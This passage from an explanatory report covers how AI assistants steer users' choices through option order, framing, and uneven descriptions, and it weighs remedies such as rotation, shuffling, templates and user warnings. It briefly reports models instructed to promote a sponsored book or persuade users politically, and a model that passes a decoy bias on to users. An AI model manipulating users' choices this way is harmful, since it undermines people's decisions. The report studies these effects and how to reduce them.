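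The gap is an imperfect measure because it would also be zero if every group's list had nothing in common with the neutral one. This explains some of the apparently good scores for news and age. The experiment is also mostly about which jobs appear in the list, not how an assistant presents them. It is useful here mainly because it shows the need to test the direction of an instruction's effect as well as its size.

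### Testing whether users choose differently

None of these experiments told an assistant to present several options neutrally and then checked which option it put first, whether it still wrote "my pick", or how long and confident each description was. The e-book experiment comes closest, but its neutral descriptions came from the catalogue, and the models that had to keep their descriptions to a similar length were also told to promote a book.

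The results for input order are a poor guide to the other channels. A model can leave out the phrase "my pick", and a developer can search its answers for the phrase and count their words. An instruction about either should be easier to follow, and much easier to enforce, than one about how the model processes a list. But an assistant that drops "my pick" can still favour Birch in other ways, so users may not choose any differently.

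A direct test would need three groups of users who choose among the same plans. The first would read the assistant's ordinary answer, and the second an answer from the same model with the neutrality instruction. The third would read a plain template that software fills in, with the plans in counterbalanced order. For each plan *j*, the steering effects then add up:

S<sub>j</sub>(ordinary, template) = S<sub>j</sub>(ordinary, instructed) + S<sub>j</sub>(instructed, template)

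The first term on the right is the steering that the instruction removes, and the second is the steering that remains. If 45% of users chose Birch after the ordinary answer, 40% after the instructed one and 33% after the template, the instruction would have removed 5 of the 12 points of steering. Detecting the 5-point difference reliably would take about 1,530 people per group, or roughly 4,600 in total. The test would measure steering relative to the template, not relative to a choice free of influence, because the template has its own frame and format.

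The table shows the evidence for each channel and for the model's own preferences, which can work through any channel. A dash means that none of these experiments tested a neutrality instruction for that channel.

| Target of the instruction | Result | Kind of evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input order | No improvement in the film ranker or GPT-4, a stronger and reversed bias in Llama 3.1, and a partial reduction in shopping agents | Audits of models | Strong evidence that the instruction can fail, weak evidence on how often it fails in current assistants |
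| Answer order | — | — | — |
| Default-like placement | — | — | — |
| Attribute framing | Lower average bias, but often a remaining difference between positive and negative questions | Audits of small open models, with changes to the question and not the answer | Weak |
| Asymmetric elaboration | A smaller difference in length after a request for similar descriptions, with an effect on choices still present | Experiment with people, using models that had a sponsored book to promote | Weak, because the models had conflicting instructions |
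| Tone | — | — | — |
| The model's own preferences | Bias removed in Claude Code but not in Codex, and "random" picks that followed the model's preferences | Audits of models and agents | Moderate for the tasks tested, weak for lists of options |

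## Tests of other remedies

Developers who don't trust an instruction to be neutral can instead run the model on several input orders, use software to arrange the answer, keep the recommendation separate from the comparison, or warn the user. These remedies cost money, take time or remove advice that some users would have welcomed.

### Averaging over input orders

Suppose a model scores five phone plans and adds 1 point to whichever it reads first. If a developer runs it on all five rotations of the list, each plan comes first once. Every plan's average score then rises by 0.2, and the bonus no longer affects the ranking.

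As with the three phone plans, rotation does not remove any effect of which plans are next to each other. Five plans have 120 possible orders, which form 24 sets of five rotations, and the developer averages over only the set that contains the input order. Only an average over all 120 orders is certain to be the same for every input order.

| Method for five plans | Model calls | Plan descriptions read |
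|---|---|---|
| One order | 1 | 5 |
| Five rotations | 5 | 25 |
| Five rotations and their reversals | 10 | 50 |
| All orders | 120 | 600 |

At one cent per call, the five rotations cost 5 cents per question and all 120 orders cost $1.20.

*Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) tested averaging over different option orders on a small model that picks an option without writing any text. The model answered 67.9% of questions correctly on average, but the share it got right in every order tested was 10.4 points lower. Averaging over two random orders cut that gap to 7.0 points, four orders cut it to 5.0 and eight to 3.5. The gap was much smaller for short lists. On one set of questions, it was 0.8 points with four options and 11.0 with 60.

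A remedy that takes less computation is to estimate once how much the model favours each position and subtract that from every answer. This widened the gap to 12.5 points, mostly on the three smallest sets of questions, where the estimate was probably too noisy. Even a good estimate would have helped little, because the effect of order seems to have varied from question to question.

Averaging over a few orders may be enough to get most of the benefit. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, had language models grade texts by choosing from a list of five described scores. Among the models that benefited from averaging over ten orders, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement in agreement with human graders, and five gave 85%. Random orders did about as well as carefully balanced ones. Asking ten times in the same order gave only 8% of the improvement,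 so a developer has to vary the order.

Even five calls may not be worthwhile when the options clearly differ. In the earlier hotel estimate, listing a hotel first in the input raised its share of users' choices by only about 0.4 percentage points with a typical model. Averaging makes more sense when the options are nearly identical or the model has a strong position bias. Averaging produces only scores, so the developer still needs a separate step to write the answer, and that step can favour one option in other ways.

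### Judging options one at a time

A developer can ask the model to score each plan in a separate short call, such as "How well does Birch suit this user, from 0 to 100?", and have software sort the scores. Because the model is never given a list, the order of the plans cannot affect its scores.

The drawback is that the model can't compare the plans. If a user asks which plan has the most data, a model that sees only Birch must guess whether 30 GB is a lot. Liu and colleagues tested an extreme version, in which the model processed each option without seeing the other options or the question. Accuracy fell from 67.9% to 60.5%. On questions about which option did *not* fit a description, it fell from 68.0% to 44.4%.

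Most of that loss seems to come from hiding the question. When the researchers redesigned the model to process each option with the question but without the other options, order stopped mattering and accuracy stayed at 67.9%. A shop that uses a commercial model cannot redesign it, but it can include the user's question in every call.

An assistant can also combine separate scoring with rotation. In *Consider, Then Choose*, Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) had models score each option alone, keep at least the top three, and compare those finalists in rotation. The rotations start from the ranking by separate scores, so the input order has no influence. With five plans and three finalists, the model processes 5 + 3² = 14 descriptions, compared with 25 for full rotation. With 20 plans and three finalists, it processes 29 instead of 400.

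With OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, shuffling the options changed 13.2% of answers in ordinary use, 6.6% after averaging over rotations and none with the combined method. The combined method was 77.0% accurate, compared with 77.2% for averaging. On a set of harder reasoning questions, two open models were 1.5 and 3.1 percentage points less accurate with the combined method than with averaging, because the right answer more often failed to reach the final.

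All these questions had right answers, but there is often no right answer to which phone plan a user should choose. A developer can shuffle the options and check whether the assistant still recommends the same plan, but it is harder to check whether the recommendation is good.

### Shuffling the answer for each user

An answer has to list one plan first, however the model judges the plans. Software can shuffle the order separately for each user, much as California rotates candidates across districts. In the invented phone-plan table, Arrow gets 46% of choices if every user sees the plans from cheapest to most expensive, and 39% if users see all six orders equally often. Shuffling takes almost no computation, and the developer doesn't need to know how large the first-place advantage is.

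The main objection to shuffling is that a good order helps people. Suppose an assistant lists three plans and puts the one that suits the user best at the top 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the plans are shuffled. If being listed first makes a plan 10 percentage points more likely to be chosen, shuffling lowers the share of users who choose their best plan by about (0.60 − 0.33) × 10 = 2.7 points. The loss would be much larger for a list of 30 hotels, because many people never reach the end. But shuffling helps if the order is based on commissions and the top plan is the best one less than a third of the time.

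A developer could limit the loss by shuffling only the options that are close in quality. Order should matter most for these, and a user who ends up with the slightly worse of two similar plans loses little. But close options are hard to identify. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, a model choosing from a list of 20 was about 93% confident even on questions where shuffling changed more than a third of its answers. The separate scores were a better guide, since answers changed most often when no option scored clearly higher than the rest.

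Random order also doesn't prove that a platform has good intentions. The economist Martino Banchio, writing for Bocconi University, argues that a platform with its own agenda does better by varying the order of its questions and recommendations, because it doesn't know each user's tastes. A waiter who always starts with the most expensive dish, for example, will persuade some diners and lose others. An auditor therefore has to check that every option has the same chance of coming first, not just that the order changes.

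### Giving every option the same template

A template can set the same fields for every plan, such as price, data, calls completed and main drawback, and limit the number of words in each field. Software can fill in the numbers and reject any answer that exceeds the limit. This directly limits how much more the assistant can say about one plan than another, and leaves it less room to sound confident about one and hesitant about another.

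Designers of patient decision aids, the leaflets and websites that help people choose between treatments, have tried this for decades. Abhyankar, Volk and colleagues (2013), in *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids*, reviewed ten studies that asked users whether an aid was balanced. Where the aid showed the options side by side, 71% to 96% of users said it was balanced. For the other four aids, two without a side-by-side display and two for which this was unclear, the figure was 16% to 57%.

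These studies covered different aids and different patients, so the layout may not explain the gap. They also measured only whether an aid seemed balanced, which is weak evidence that it was neutral. Most people in the e-book experiment reported no bias from a chatbot that was strongly promoting one book.

The order of a template's fields can also steer users. Ubel, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *Testing whether decision aids introduce cognitive biases*, gave 663 women at high risk of breast cancer a decision aid about tamoxifen, a drug that lowers the risk. Women thought more favourably of the drug when they read about its risks before its benefits. This difference disappeared among women who also received information about competing health risks. For phone plans, "97% of calls completed" might similarly mean more beside the figure for a typical network.

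A template has no place for unexpected facts, such as Arrow's lack of coverage at the user's home. Requiring equal length causes a similar problem. An operation may have more serious risks than a course of exercises, and a writer who has to describe each in 40 words must either cut real risks or pad the exercises with trivial ones. It seems better to require answers to the same questions for every option and let their length differ.

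### Showing both sides of a number

A simple remedy for attribute framing is to give both figures, for example that a phone plan completes 97 of every 100 calls and drops 3. Gigerenzer (2014), in *Should patients listen to how doctors frame messages?*, recommends this to doctors. He regards a single frame as an unspoken recommendation, which a doctor can avoid by giving both figures.

The framing effect that a remedy must cancel is large. *The Effect of How Outcomes Are Framed on Decisions* cites a review in which people were about 1.5 times as likely to prefer surgery when they read about survival as when they read about deaths. If 40% chose surgery after reading about deaths, about 60% would choose it after reading about survival.

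Kreiner and Gamliel (2015), in *Looking at Both Sides of the Coin*, tested the remedy with 400 people. Participants judged beef described as 80% lean or 20% fat, and a basketball player described as making 70% or missing 30% of his free throws. The table shows the difference in judgments between the positive and negative descriptions, in standard deviations.

| Format | One figure | Both figures |
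|---|---|---|
| Written | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| Spoken | 1.18 | 0.09 |

Neither of the remaining differences was significant. Each was based on only about 100 people, however, so the written difference could plausibly be as large as 0.5. The spoken result is useful for voice assistants, whose listeners can't look back at a number. Participants gave ratings rather than making choices, so the experiment does not show how many choices the second figure would change.

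Showing both survival and death rates stops the assistant from choosing a frame, but it doesn't reliably put users halfway between the responses each frame produces alone. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw both rates leaned towards surgery, as did those who saw survival rates alone. Doctors in Geneva who saw both rates, along with the relative reduction in deaths, responded more like those who saw death rates alone: 70% rated a new drug as more effective than an old one, compared with 68% of those who saw only death rates and 52% of those who saw only survival rates.

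The other drawback is clutter, because describing one attribute of three plans takes six numbers, two for each plan. A picture may be easier to read. *Communicating side effect risks in a tamoxifen prophylaxis decision aid* (2008) found that pictographs, which show a risk as a group of small icons, made the figures easier to understand and reduced bias from how they were presented. A row of 100 dots with three coloured red shows the completed and dropped calls at once.

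### Warning the user

Instead of changing the answer, a developer can try to make users more resistant to its influence. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning said that language models can be instructed to persuade and may emphasise one side of an issue. Participants then discussed a political topic with GPT-4.1 or Grok 4.5, which had been instructed to change their views.

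Without a warning, people moved an average of 8.4 points out of 100 in the model's direction. The warning reduced this movement by 48% (95% interval: 37% to 60%). Trust in generative AI did not fall significantly, so the warning does not seem to have put people off AI altogether.

Some participants in the second experiment learned which way the model would argue, as well as getting a general warning. This is close to disclosing a nudge, but it made no significant difference beyond the general warning. A line such as "This answer is designed to favour Birch" might add little to a general warning, though the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

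The result may not carry over to lists of products. A forewarned person can resist the arguments a political opponent makes in a chat, but listing a product first or describing its rival dully presents no argument to resist. In the e-book experiment, a warning and a "Sponsored" label together did not significantly reduce the share of people who chose the promoted book. A warning could also make users discount good advice along with bad. Orchinik and Rand tested only models instructed to persuade, so they could not measure that loss.

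### Asking an AI to correct one's own bias

*How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), by the British behavioural research organisation BIT, tests whether an AI can help people notice their own errors. BIT gave 3,793 British and American adults a series of imaginary decisions. One group had no AI, another could consult Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a third had to consult it before answering. A fourth had to consult a version that encouraged reflection instead of giving answers.

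In one problem, a taxi driver chooses between a route that makes 15% of drivers late and one that makes 11% late. The driver takes the better route and either arrives on time or gets stuck behind a truck. Without AI, getting stuck raised the share choosing the worse route next time by 32 percentage points. In the group that had to consult the AI, the increase was 10 points, significantly smaller than in either of the other two AI groups.

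In another problem, people had booked a hotel meeting room before a library offered a better one free. Without AI, having paid $300 instead of $30 for the hotel room made people 29 percentage points more likely to keep it. After required advice, the effect was 16 points. Neither optional advice nor prompts to reflect reduced the effect significantly.

The advice did harm when people chose between magazine subscriptions. Some people could choose only between online access for $59 and print plus online access for $125. Others also saw a print-only subscription for $125, a decoy that makes the combined offer look like a bargain. The decoy had this effect on people who had to consult AI, but not on people without it. In BIT's own trials, the model sometimes explained the trick correctly and then called the combined offer the most logical choice. This shows that a model can identify a bias and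 still pass it on to users, although the experiment changed the set of options, not just their presentation.

The help did not last, as the groups did not differ significantly when people later faced similar problems without AI. Of those required to consult the AI, 70% finished the study, compared with 94% of those without it. BIT attributes the higher dropout rate to the extra time and effort involved. Those who stayed may have been more willing to take the AI's advice, so the results are less reliable than those of an ordinary randomized comparison.

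### Separating the recommendation from the comparison

An assistant can describe all three plans first and add "my pick is Birch" at the end, or give a pick only if the user asks. Both changes let users form a view before they learn the assistant's. The experiment on Amazon's review summaries suggests that the order matters, since a summary changed people's ratings about twice as much when they read it before the reviews as when they read it afterwards. BIT's results suggest that optional advice has less influence on average than advice people must consult. Reducing the assistant's influence protects users from bad picks but also means that some miss out on good advice.

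Whether a pick helps depends on how often it is right. Suppose that a pick adds 14 points to a plan's share and takes 7 points from each of the other two, and that users follow good and bad picks equally. If the pick is the user's best plan with probability *q*, the share of users who end up with their best plan changes by

14*q* − 7(1 − *q*) = 21*q* − 7 points

The pick adds about 12 points at *q* = 0.9 and 5.6 at *q* = 0.6, but takes away 2.8 at *q* = 0.2. Withholding a pick therefore loses a lot of benefit when the assistant knows what the user needs, even without counting the time the pick saves. A commission that lowers *q* can make the same two words harmful.

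Removing the words "my pick" may also just hide the recommendation, since a model can favour Birch in other ways. Gigerenzer notes that doctors who fear being sued may avoid an explicit recommendation and signal one through how they frame the options. Users can more easily recognise and question a recommendation that is explicit.

An open recommendation serves the user better than enforced symmetry when the user has stated a goal and the facts settle which option meets it. In the taxi problem, for example, the driver wants to arrive on time and one route is late less often. Similarly, the assistant should recommend Birch to someone who needs 20 GB a month at the lowest price, because Arrow has too little data and Cedar costs $10 more. Describing all three at equal length would make that user repeat a comparison the assistant has already made. Giving the reason for the recommendation also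 lets the user catch a mistake, such as a 20 GB requirement that the assistant took from an old conversation.

The facts may not settle which of two treatments for a bad knee a patient should choose, because patients differ in how they weigh pain now against the risks of an operation. In such cases, the assistant can compare the treatments first and then give conditional advice, such as exercises for a patient who wants to avoid surgery and the operation for one who can't accept another year of pain. If the assistant's operator earns more from one of the treatments, even a well-reasoned recommendation deserves less trust, and the patient has good reason to ask for the comparison alone.
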